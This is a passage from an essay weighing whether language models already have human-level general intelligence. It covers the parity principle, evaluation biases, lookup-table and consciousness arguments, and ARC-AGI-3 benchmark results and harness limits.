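Step 4 follows only if the same standard applies to people and machines. The authors therefore rely on a parity principle, under which a limit that does not disqualify a person should not disqualify a machine. They use it to answer most of the ten objections they consider.

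### Bodies, world models and parity

The principle works by counterexample. If a critic says that general intelligence requires some feature that models lack, a defender can point to a person who also lacks it and whom everybody considers intelligent. One such person is enough, because the critic has claimed that the feature is necessary.

The authors answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and whom nobody thought less intelligent for it. They add that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, replied that Hawking did have a body, and that those who stress bodies usually do so because an intelligent system has to adapt to feedback from its surroundings. Hawking had also grown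 up with a body that moved normally, so his case shows that general intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without a body. The alien is a better counterexample, but it is imaginary.

Some critics object that models have no internal picture of the physical world. The authors reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system has one to the extent that it can say what happens to a glass dropped on tiles and what would have happened if it had landed on a pillow. This reply relies little on parity between people and models. It depends on defining a world model by the answers it produces, and a critic who means a particular kind of internal structure won't accept that definition.

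Similar replies answer three other complaints. Critics say that models need too much data, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They say that models don't set their own goals, but the Oracle of Delphi only answered questions. They also say that models assert falsehoods, but people do too.

Answering objections one at a time can show that a mind can do without any one of these features, but not that it can do without all of them at once. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with neurological deficits, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and says that such patients can still be generally intelligent. That seems right about each deficit, but a patient who cannot form new memories still has a body, goals and decades of earlier experience, and a person who cannot move still remembers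 yesterday. The argument therefore depends on the positive evidence in step 3.

### Who is moving the goalposts?

Chen and colleagues also complain about how critics who see models as "stochastic parrots" respond to that evidence. On this view, models recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. In a passage quoted in a page of extracts, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they say that a hypothesis which is revised after each success, so that it always predicts failure just beyond what models can do, is "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

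The charge is fair against anyone who predicts a failure, sees a success and then predicts the next failure just as confidently. Byrnes came close to this when he said that expert programming by models was only recombination. But unlike a dogmatist, he also described in advance an experiment that could prove him wrong, the one with linear algebra removed from the training data.

Critics sometimes have good reason to drop a test that models have passed. In *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. It had probably seen the earlier problems. A researcher who then asks for new problems is fixing the test without changing the standard for success.

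In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the reverse accusation, that the optimists have changed the standard. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and argue that Chen and colleagues replaced this with success on benchmarks. That is a little unfair, because Chen and colleagues' commentary also appeals to conversation and practical work. But achieving goals in many environments clearly takes more than answering questions well, so the Oracle of Delphi would not have met the older definition.

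### Human-centred bias in testing models

Even an agreed standard can mislead if researchers apply it unevenly. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) start from Chomsky's distinction between competence, here meaning what a system can do under ideal conditions, and performance, what it does on a test. Psychologists know that a student can pass a test without competence by cheating, and that a competent student may fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf observe that with language models, researchers worry almost exclusively about good performance without competence.

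They call overlooking cases like the nervous student "auxiliary oversight", which means assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability when something incidental to the test may have caused it. In one of their examples, Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. But matching the conditions doesn't always close a gap. Altabaa and colleagues also gave their models solved examples, and the models still failed on long strings of brackets.

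A failure can also come from too little computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can take more or fewer internal steps before it answers. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few steps the model favoured "jars", but after more steps it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". More computation removed the error, so the model's early failure on this sentence was a matter of degree.

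Other cases are harder to judge. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and the models got worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop. But defenders who can blame any failure on a side demand of the task are retreating, just as Chen and colleagues say the critics do. To guard against this, Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model to check whether the failure comes from the mechanism that produces its successes or from something else. Researchers can do this for small networks.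 One such network had learned a general method for a type of addition, but memorized answers kept interfering until further training removed them.

The second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by a method that people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds by a general procedure unlike the human one. They say the model can add because its procedure works on new numbers, whereas looking up sums in a giant memorized table would not count as adding.

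Those who argue that the difference is one of degree anticipate the reply that human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and so the proper standard. They accept it as a starting point. But if the definition of an ability includes facts about brains, a silicon machine fails whatever experiments show, which is a good reason to keep neurons out of the definition. Whether a model's method is as general as a person's is a separate question that has to be settled for each ability.

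### Ability in degrees

In their July 2026 survey, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann blame much of the resistance on two misconceptions. One is that a simple training objective can produce only simple processing. They reply that evolution's objective is just survival and reproduction, yet it has led animals to defend territories and form social bonds. They also cite research that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model internally identified the state as Texas, then used that to reach Austin, though nobody had trained it specifically to reason in two steps.

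The other misconception is that a system either has a cognitive ability at the human level or lacks it entirely. The main example is theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In the classic test, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the test-taker must say what someone who sees only the label will think is inside. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tests of this type, and found that GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then changed the test by making the bag transparent. The older GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the person would now know about the popcorn, and Ullman concluded that models probably have no theory of mind. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that people can see into a transparent bag. The models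 had apparently made these errors more because they missed that fact than because they lacked the concept of belief.

Keller and Eisenmann argue that this makes sense only if theory of mind comes in degrees, as it does among people. If one failure proved that an ability was absent, most people would lack most abilities. They conclude only that it is premature to rule out that models understand in the way people do.

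Two systems can have different amounts of the same ability and still differ in kind, in the sense that more of the same resource would not remove the difference. For example, running speed is a single scale, but no amount of training will let a person outrun a horse. So Keller and Eisenmann's argument refutes the claim that a model that fails a test has none of the ability, but it doesn't establish whether larger models, or models trained on more data, will close the gap.

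*CogBattery* (July 2026) gave 54 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) text versions of 13 standard psychology experiments and compared the results with published human data. Larger models did not consistently match the human results more closely. This counts against the idea that scale makes models steadily more humanlike, but it is weaker evidence about ability, since a model can also move away from the human pattern by avoiding human mistakes.

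### Same flaw, different cause or size

The parity principle shows that a flaw is compatible with intelligence, but not that the flaw has the same cause or is equally large in a person and a machine. Suppose the freight clerk gives one customer in a thousand the wrong delivery date, usually late on a Friday, while a model gives the wrong date to one in twenty, regardless of the hour. Knowing that people make mistakes too doesn't help the company predict how many mistakes each will make or whether rest would reduce them.

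People and models sometimes make similar mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave both groups everyday reasoning problems in pairs that differed by as little as one word. The change could raise or lower accuracy in both groups, often on the same items. Different models also made very similar errors. This is some of the best evidence that the difference is one of degree, because it concerns where the mistakes occur as well as how many there are. It also weakens the common argument that a model cannot have understood a problem if it fails when the problem is reworded, since people fail in this way too.

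A broader set of questions gave a different result. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), from November, human raters did worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and best on questions about images (84%). Eighteen models did best on mathematics and algorithms (98%) and worst on images (83%). Only the order of the categories is comparable, because the two groups answered different sets of questions, all written to make models fail. That order was reversed, and the same thing happened within categories. Logical deduction was hardest for people but nearly always easy for models, which had trouble counting objects in pictures. Questions that all four raters got right were no easier for the models than questions that one rater had missed.

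A reversed order might still be due to resources. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suspects that models see poorly because developers have usually trained the vision component separately and attached it later. The commenter expects joint training to fix this once companies pay for the data. If so, the weakness is real but is weak evidence about what kind of mind models have.

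Differences in the pattern of errors are a more serious problem for step 3 of the argument, that models supply more evidence than people demand of each other. People can demand so little evidence because they know how other people go wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses haiku to explain this. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few correct haiku rule out that mistake. In the paper's terms, an interpretation of a concept is a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and people hold only a small number of wrong interpretations. A short test can rule them all out. If a model can hold wrong interpretations that no person would, it may pass the same test and still have the concept wrong.

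*Position* (2025) makes the same point about formal tests. Psychologists calibrate an intelligence test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and a model is not part of that population. The model still gets a score, but nobody has shown that the score measures the same trait as it does in people. Mitchell adds that such tests rest on the assumption that the candidate has not memorized much of the internet.

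Chen and colleagues have a partial answer, since they never relied on a single exam, and models answer far more questions, on far more subjects, than any person. Each additional kind of success rules out more wrong interpretations. But the evidence has to include tests designed around the ways models go wrong, because exams written to catch human errors may miss those, however many a model passes. *CogBattery* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. When models stated their confidence in words, it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's confidence did, but the probabilities that the same models assigned to their answers did so about as well as people. A researcher who used only the stated confidence would have concluded that the models lacked a human ability, while one who used only the probabilities would have missed a difference that affects anyone who relies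 on what the model writes.

### A definition that shifts

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics reply that some of these tasks involve moving a body, the authors call that requirement anthropocentric. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found this puzzling because the authors had defined general intelligence by what humans do. A disembodied alien might well be intelligent, he wrote, but it would not have general intelligence as they had defined it.

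Their best defence is in the article itself, where they say they use real and hypothetical cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", to "triangulate the contours of the concept" rather than stipulate a definition. On this account, the human-task definition is a first approximation, and the alien is a reason to revise it. This is an honest method that philosophers often use. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the revised version in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. It requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", with well-known cases fixing what is sufficient. Breadth covers mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks.

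This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the evidence supports only the revised definition, and a reader who hears that models have human-level intelligence will probably think of the first one. The conclusion also depends heavily on which cases are chosen. If the list includes oracles but not apprentices, a system that answers questions brilliantly and learns nothing from them qualifies easily. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a related problem in all definitions based on matching human performance. They don't specify which humans or which tasks, so whoever makes the claim can choose a favourable comparison. Chen and colleagues do say that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, which is a deliberately low standard. A commenter on Leiter Reports objected that a person with a model's memory and computing power ought to do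 much better than average, and compared the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight.

### Is there one thing to measure?

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks that the article gets some details wrong but that its question is the bigger problem. He writes that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", and that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a collection for a single thing. He therefore answers the question in the article's title with yes in one sense and no in another. He also dislikes the shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of Commander Data from *Star Trek* even when, as here, the authors distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence.

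Even the appeal to Alan Turing is weaker than it looks. The authors assume, as they think he would have, that humans have general intelligence, and they set aside the view that nobody has it. Kenny Easwaran noted on Daily Nous that Turing's paper asks whether machines can think, and uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title.

Dropping the term AGI would meet the complaint about wording. As for the grab bag, a contributor to Leiter Reports observed that many people already treat intelligence as a cluster concept, which applies when enough related features are present, though no single one is essential. "Game" and "healthy" are useful words that work this way. Chen and colleagues similarly deny that there is a sharp threshold and allow that individuals have different profiles of strengths. Researchers can then measure those profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) draws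 on psychology and neuroscience to list the separate abilities that seem to matter. It presents the list as a starting point, since machines may not need every human ability and may have some that people lack.

A profile of abilities does not show how much each one should count. A model might prove theorems better than nearly anyone but retain nothing from one week to the next. Chen and colleagues could call it generally intelligent because of the theorems, but Patel, who wanted an editor that improved with practice, still couldn't use it for that job.

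## The case that the processes differ even where the results match

Suppose the freight company's clerk and its language model give the same answer to every case for a month. By Chen and colleagues' standard, this is evidence that they have the same ability. A third group of writers accepts the results but denies they show that the model reasons as the clerk does, or that it reasons at all. A difference in process could matter when the company gets a case unlike any from that month.

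### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the comments on Daily Nous that intelligence can't be defined by behaviour alone. His example is a look-up table, which stores an output for every possible input. A large enough table could in principle give a suitable typed reply to anything a person typed, yet nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who wrote it.

Behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence, but Maudlin says that inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, which has to use everything known about the case. People know that another person has a human brain and, usually, isn't reading the answers off a phone. They also know that a model did not grow up or go to school, and that a large team of engineers built it. So the same words can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a model,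 without any bias from the listener. Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple was grown, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation apples.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes how such a table would work. Programmers list every conversation with sensible replies that someone could type within an hour. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C. It can answer anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once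 by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block's conclusion is narrower than Maudlin's. Block rules out one way of producing intelligent behaviour but doesn't require all intelligent systems to work alike. Maudlin requires a system to do what people do "in appropriately similar ways". A model could fail that test without working like a lookup table.

### Size, new inputs and aliens

One reply is that the table could not exist. Block himself considered a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's test might use 100 of them, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises a calculation, based on the physical limits on storing and sending information, that a memorizing machine could pass a Turing test for a few seconds at most.

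Block and Maudlin answer that the table only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition, though *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Chen and colleagues offer behaviour as evidence, and evidence only has to exclude explanations that might be true. Anyone who has talked to a machine for an hour can be sure that it isn't a table. Maudlin adds that language models are proof that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be bigger than the visible universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

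In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, julianrdcosta calculates how much larger a lookup table of a language model's responses would be than the model itself. Pythia 12b, a fairly small model, has a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and a context window of 2,048, so there are 50,688^2,048 ways to fill the window, or roughly 10^9,636. A table of its responses would take up about 10^9,641 bytes, while the model takes up about 40 gigabytes. The model can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of its responses, so it must produce nearly all of them by some more general procedure.

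But a program can handle new inputs without understanding them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum had not foreseen that sentence, and the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought that a modest store of conversations combined with tricks like these might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. He also said that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. So a model's intelligence depends on how general its procedure is, which a conversation may not reveal.

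Another reply is that an alien might be intelligent by quite different means, and Block agrees. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films, until psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide then that the Martians were never intelligent. Maudlin would also more readily call a silicon-based alien intelligent, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as people did. When another commenter asked whether a system like a language model could ever do well enough to count as intelligent on its results alone, Maudlin answered no.

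Evolution seems the wrong criterion. An alien's conversation would be good evidence mainly because nobody had trained the alien on human conversation. Developers train models on human text, so sounding human is weak evidence in a model's case, like the look of the apple. By the same reasoning, results that a model could not have copied, such as a correct solution to a problem nobody had solved, should count for much more. Maudlin's argument supports being selective about evidence, but not his flat refusal to be persuaded by output.

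### Are minds and models both black boxes?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. He calls this symmetry fictitious. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, and the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, so human behaviour has no explanation that rivals intelligence and needs none. But engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimization of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle explains what models do, so we need not suppose that they understand. He says that establishing artificial general intelligence would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

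No machine could meet that standard, however able it was, because a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. A complete mechanical explanation can't rule out intelligence, since people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Token prediction is also only the training objective, and as Keller and Eisenmann argue, a simple objective need not produce simple processing. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) likewise argue that calling models "just next-token predictors" doesn't count against them without further justification.

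The philosopher Edward Feser holds that simulating intelligence is different from having it, so no improvement in the simulation turns it into the real thing. His criticism doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the mechanism. Block took a similar view of an imaginary computer that predicts what a philosopher will type by calculating the path of every particle in his body. Block thought this machine was calculating trajectories, not doing philosophy. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) replies that when a model imitates the steps people take when they think through a problem, the imitation is itself reasoning because it can produce new information. It adds that some human thinking is also fast and habitual, and rests on experience that the thinker never puts into words.

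The reply holds for storms, since a simulated storm gets nobody wet, but not for addition, since a simulated addition gives the actual sum. Reasoning is like addition to the extent that its purpose is to reach correct conclusions. If Feser means something more by intelligence, such as understanding what the conclusions mean, then performance can neither refute nor support his view.

### Three levels of comparison

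Much of this dispute arises because "process" can mean several things. Keller and Eisenmann describe three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed analyzing any system that handles information: the problem it solves and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries it out. For example, one chip can multiply single digits by looking up the answer in a stored table of all 100 products, while another calculates each product by shifting and adding. They solve the same problem by different procedures. A child who shifts and adds on paper uses the second chip's procedure with different machinery.

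The levels are harder to separate in a neural network, because its weights are part of both the machinery and the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore predicts that some explanations of these systems will cross levels. Matching behaviour doesn't show which procedure people use either. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that psychologists have taken various human abilities as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols, but neural networks now show similar behaviour, which undermines that evidence.

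CogGym is a collection of 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares people's answers in these experiments with those of 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments concern common sense, such as how much blame a person deserves or where a moving object will go, and many have no correct answer. The main measure, R², shows how closely a model's average answers follow people's across the questions in an experiment. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other, after correcting for the smaller samples, gave 0.92 or more in all three.

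Larger models fitted the human answers better. This conflicts with *CogBattery*, which found no consistent trend, but CogGym covers far more experiments and probably deserves more weight. Greater accuracy does not seem to explain the gap between the models' answers and people's. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy scores, people got 79% right and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Noise in the human data does not explain the gap either. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

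CogGym measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not how capable the model is or how it reaches its answers. A table of average human answers would get a perfect score. A low score shows that something differs, but the cause could just as easily be trouble interpreting video or different moral views as a different way of reasoning. Wu and colleagues did not analyse response times, which might have provided some evidence about the steps involved.

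### Looking for the procedure

A better way to compare procedures is to change something and see whether people and models react alike. The linguist Shalom Lappin reviews several experiments of this kind in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026). In one, people and models rate how natural a sentence sounds. If people read other text first, even irrelevant text, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, apparently because reading it takes up attention. When researchers used a picture instead, people's ratings hardly moved, but the models' ratings shifted towards the middle. With no picture, the same kinds of model had matched human ratings closely, with correlations of up to 0.89. The researchers suggest that people can ignore a picture while judging a sentence, whereas a model takes in everything in its context window.

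Lappin sees the same contrast in grammar. Lampinen found that models can outdo people at matching verbs to distant subjects, possibly because models have perfect access to all the earlier words, while people have to filter what they keep. This is partly a difference in resources, but it has led to different strategies. Lappin also describes a comparison of 60 human stories about film clips with stories by five models. The human stories scored higher on a combined measure of coherence (0.50, against 0.32 to 0.45) and were less predictable. The second finding is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured predictability with language models, and text that resembles their own may be easier for them to predict.

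In the other half of his review, Lappin argues that models reason mainly by recognising patterns. BERT, a model from 2018, did suspiciously well at judging whether one sentence follows from another even after researchers had trained it on meaningless sentences. In a study of diagnostic quizzes, removing the brain scans made no significant difference to most models' scores, which suggests that they relied on the written symptoms. In another study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 got worse at planning problems, such as finding the shortest route, as the number of items grew. Lappin concludes that models are "neither stochastic parrots nor agents of general intelligence". His evidence on language is fairly strong, but his evidence on reasoning comes largely from models that newer ones have overtaken. The planning study also tested no people, so it can't show that people would have solved the problems differently.

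A person and a model may reach the same correct answer by different reasoning. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 was more accurate than people when it received the grids as text. But when the researchers asked models to state the rules, some of the rules they gave relied on shortcuts and missed the idea the puzzle's designers intended. People saw the grids as pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with text.

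Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal its procedure. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people to identify which steps in such a text depended on which others. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Even when a large majority agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that people and models tend to fail on the same problems. This is some evidence for shared procedures, but a problem can be hard for two solvers for different reasons.

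Nobody disputes that brains and computers differ physically. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues note in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that brains compute with their own molecules and use very little power, while digital computers use a lot of power to simulate a model's network.

Some physical differences do not affect behaviour. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares two four-unit networks. In the first, every unit reads the other three. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it with 69.7% reliability. The designers chose the error rates so that, in both networks, the output two steps later equals the input about 58% of the time, whatever the starting state. No test of inputs and outputs could tell the networks apart. But the first has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure of how much a system does as a whole beyond what its separated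 parts do, and the chain has none. This difference matters a great deal to the theory, held by some researchers, that consciousness is integrated information.

### Fixed networks and consciousness

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that current language models are not conscious. His argument relies on replacing one system with another that behaves identically but works differently inside. To test a theory of consciousness, observers compare what it predicts a system experiences, based on the system's inner workings, with what they infer from the system's behaviour. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes one such theory, recurrent processing theory, in which experience arises from local feedback loops in the brain. This theory predicts that a network without loops has no experience. Suppose an experimenter replaces a network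 that has loops with one that has none but gives identical outputs. The theory's prediction changes but the inference from behaviour does not, so the two no longer match, and Hoel counts the theory as false. A theory that predicted experience from behaviour alone would avoid the mismatch, but no experiment could ever contradict it, so Hoel calls it trivial.

A language model with fixed weights is easy to replace with a different system that gives the same outputs. Hoel's *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, lists three substitutes: a very wide network with a single hidden layer, the shortest program that produces those outputs, and a look-up table. Hoel argues that only a trivial theory could count the table as conscious, so any other theory that counts the model as conscious must rely on something the model has and the table lacks. Replacing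 the model with the table removes that feature without changing the behaviour, so by his argument the theory fails the test. He concludes that no acceptable theory can count the model as conscious, and therefore that it isn't.

Hoel says people escape this argument if consciousness depends on continual learning. He calls a system static if the same input cannot produce different outputs at different times, apart from randomness and changes that inputs did not cause. A table is static, so it can't stand in for the clerk, who was puzzled by a complaint in January and answers the same complaint quickly in June. Hoel treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and his proof does not rule out consciousness in a model during training.

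The conclusion rests on several assumptions, including Hoel's openly stated one that an informative scientific theory of consciousness exists. jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that this excludes illusionism and interactionist dualism from the start. Illusionism holds that there is nothing to explain beyond what consciousness does and why people report it. Interactionist dualism holds that a non-physical mind affects matter. Hoel replies that models would not be conscious on either view. This does not follow for illusionism, because an illusionist could use the word "conscious" for whatever produces such reports in people, and a model might have something that plays the same role.

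Hoel also assumes that a substitute counts even if nobody can build it. julianrdcosta objects that a table too big for the galaxy has no behaviour to observe. Hoel answers that a well-defined machine that would disprove general relativity would be a problem for the theory even if it were too big to build, and that his other substitutes are smaller. This seems a fair answer. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes the more serious objection that a substitute with the same inputs and outputs can have a different mechanism. Someone who holds a theory about mechanisms can therefore consistently say that the original is conscious and the substitute isn't. They then have to accept that behaviour is sometimes misleading evidence, but Block and Maudlin already had a reason to believe that because of the table.

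Finally, the argument depends on what counts as part of the system. A model receives the whole conversation again with each new message, and Hoel treats this record as external memory, part of the input. The same conversation then always gives the same probabilities for the next word, so the model is static. But if the system includes the context window or a file of notes, the same question can get one answer on Monday and another on Friday, and the system is not static by his definition. The clerk's brain also contains records of the past that change later answers. Hoel needs a reason to count those records as part of the clerk but not the notes as part of the model. He speculates that consciousness may require a kind of learning that does not read from or write to a separate memory.

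Hoel also proposes that models adapt poorly to new situations because they are not conscious. His proof does not support this, because a lookup table could replace any fixed network, however well that network handled new situations.

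## Learning an unfamiliar task

To test Hoel's suggestion that models adapt poorly to new situations, and Sutskever's claim that they generalize much worse than people, researchers need tasks that no model met in training. Otherwise a model that succeeds may only be recombining what it learned in training, as Byrnes said of expert programming. The best-known set of such tasks is ARC-AGI-3, 135 small computer games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, says the organisation's purpose is to understand the gap between what people and AI can learn. At the release, the best models scored under 1%. By mid-November one had scored 100%, though with a more generous harness.

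### Games without instructions

In each game the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game with a container and some paint. One key rotates the container and another dips it, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. The game waits for each move, so fast reflexes don't help.

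The designers tried to make sure that knowledge wouldn't help much either. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects, and no conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the understanding that objects still exist when hidden. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Each game starts with an easy tutorial level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

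To find games that people could solve, the foundation had 486 members of the public try 414 candidates. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Successful attempts took a median of eight minutes. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people as a group, though any one person might have failed quite a few.

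An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the testers who finished it. The agent's score for that level is (h/a)², where h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the agent takes. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5.

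Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An agent finishes level one in 20 actions, level two in 25 and level three in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, (20/25)² = 0.64, (20/40)² = 0.25, and 0 for each of the last two levels. Its score for the game is (1×1 + 2×0.64 + 3×0.25)/15, or about 20%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra on a level, but the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all the games.

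Only moves that affect the game count as actions, and a model can think for any length of time before each one. The score therefore measures how much experience an agent needed, but not how much computing it used.

An average person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. About half of those who finish a level lose points for taking more actions than the median, and those who never finish it score zero. A forum user called momom2 calls the contrast between humans at 100% and models below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce the result they wanted. The complaint is reasonable as applied to the headline figure, but the models of early 2026 still scored far below 48%.

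### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal setup. The model receives the grid and replies with a move, and the text of its reply carries over to the next turn, but it has no tools for running code. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models with this setup, at 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These official scores come from 55 unpublished games, which ARC Prize calls the semi-private set. Scores on the 25 games it has published as a demonstration mean less because those games are easier.

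In May ARC Prize's staff went through 160 recordings of games by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. Most often, the models noticed what a key did but couldn't use this to make a plan. In the paint game, Opus had identified the rotating and dipping keys by its sixth move but never worked out that it should turn the container to suit the pattern before dipping it. Both models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris and Frogger, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. Finishing a level could also mislead them. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. At the time, these failures were good evidence for the view that models match patterns and don't learn.

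GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, which puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They found two causes in the harness. First, after every move, it discarded the private reasoning that the model writes before it replies. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so Sol could look back over about 42 grids at most.

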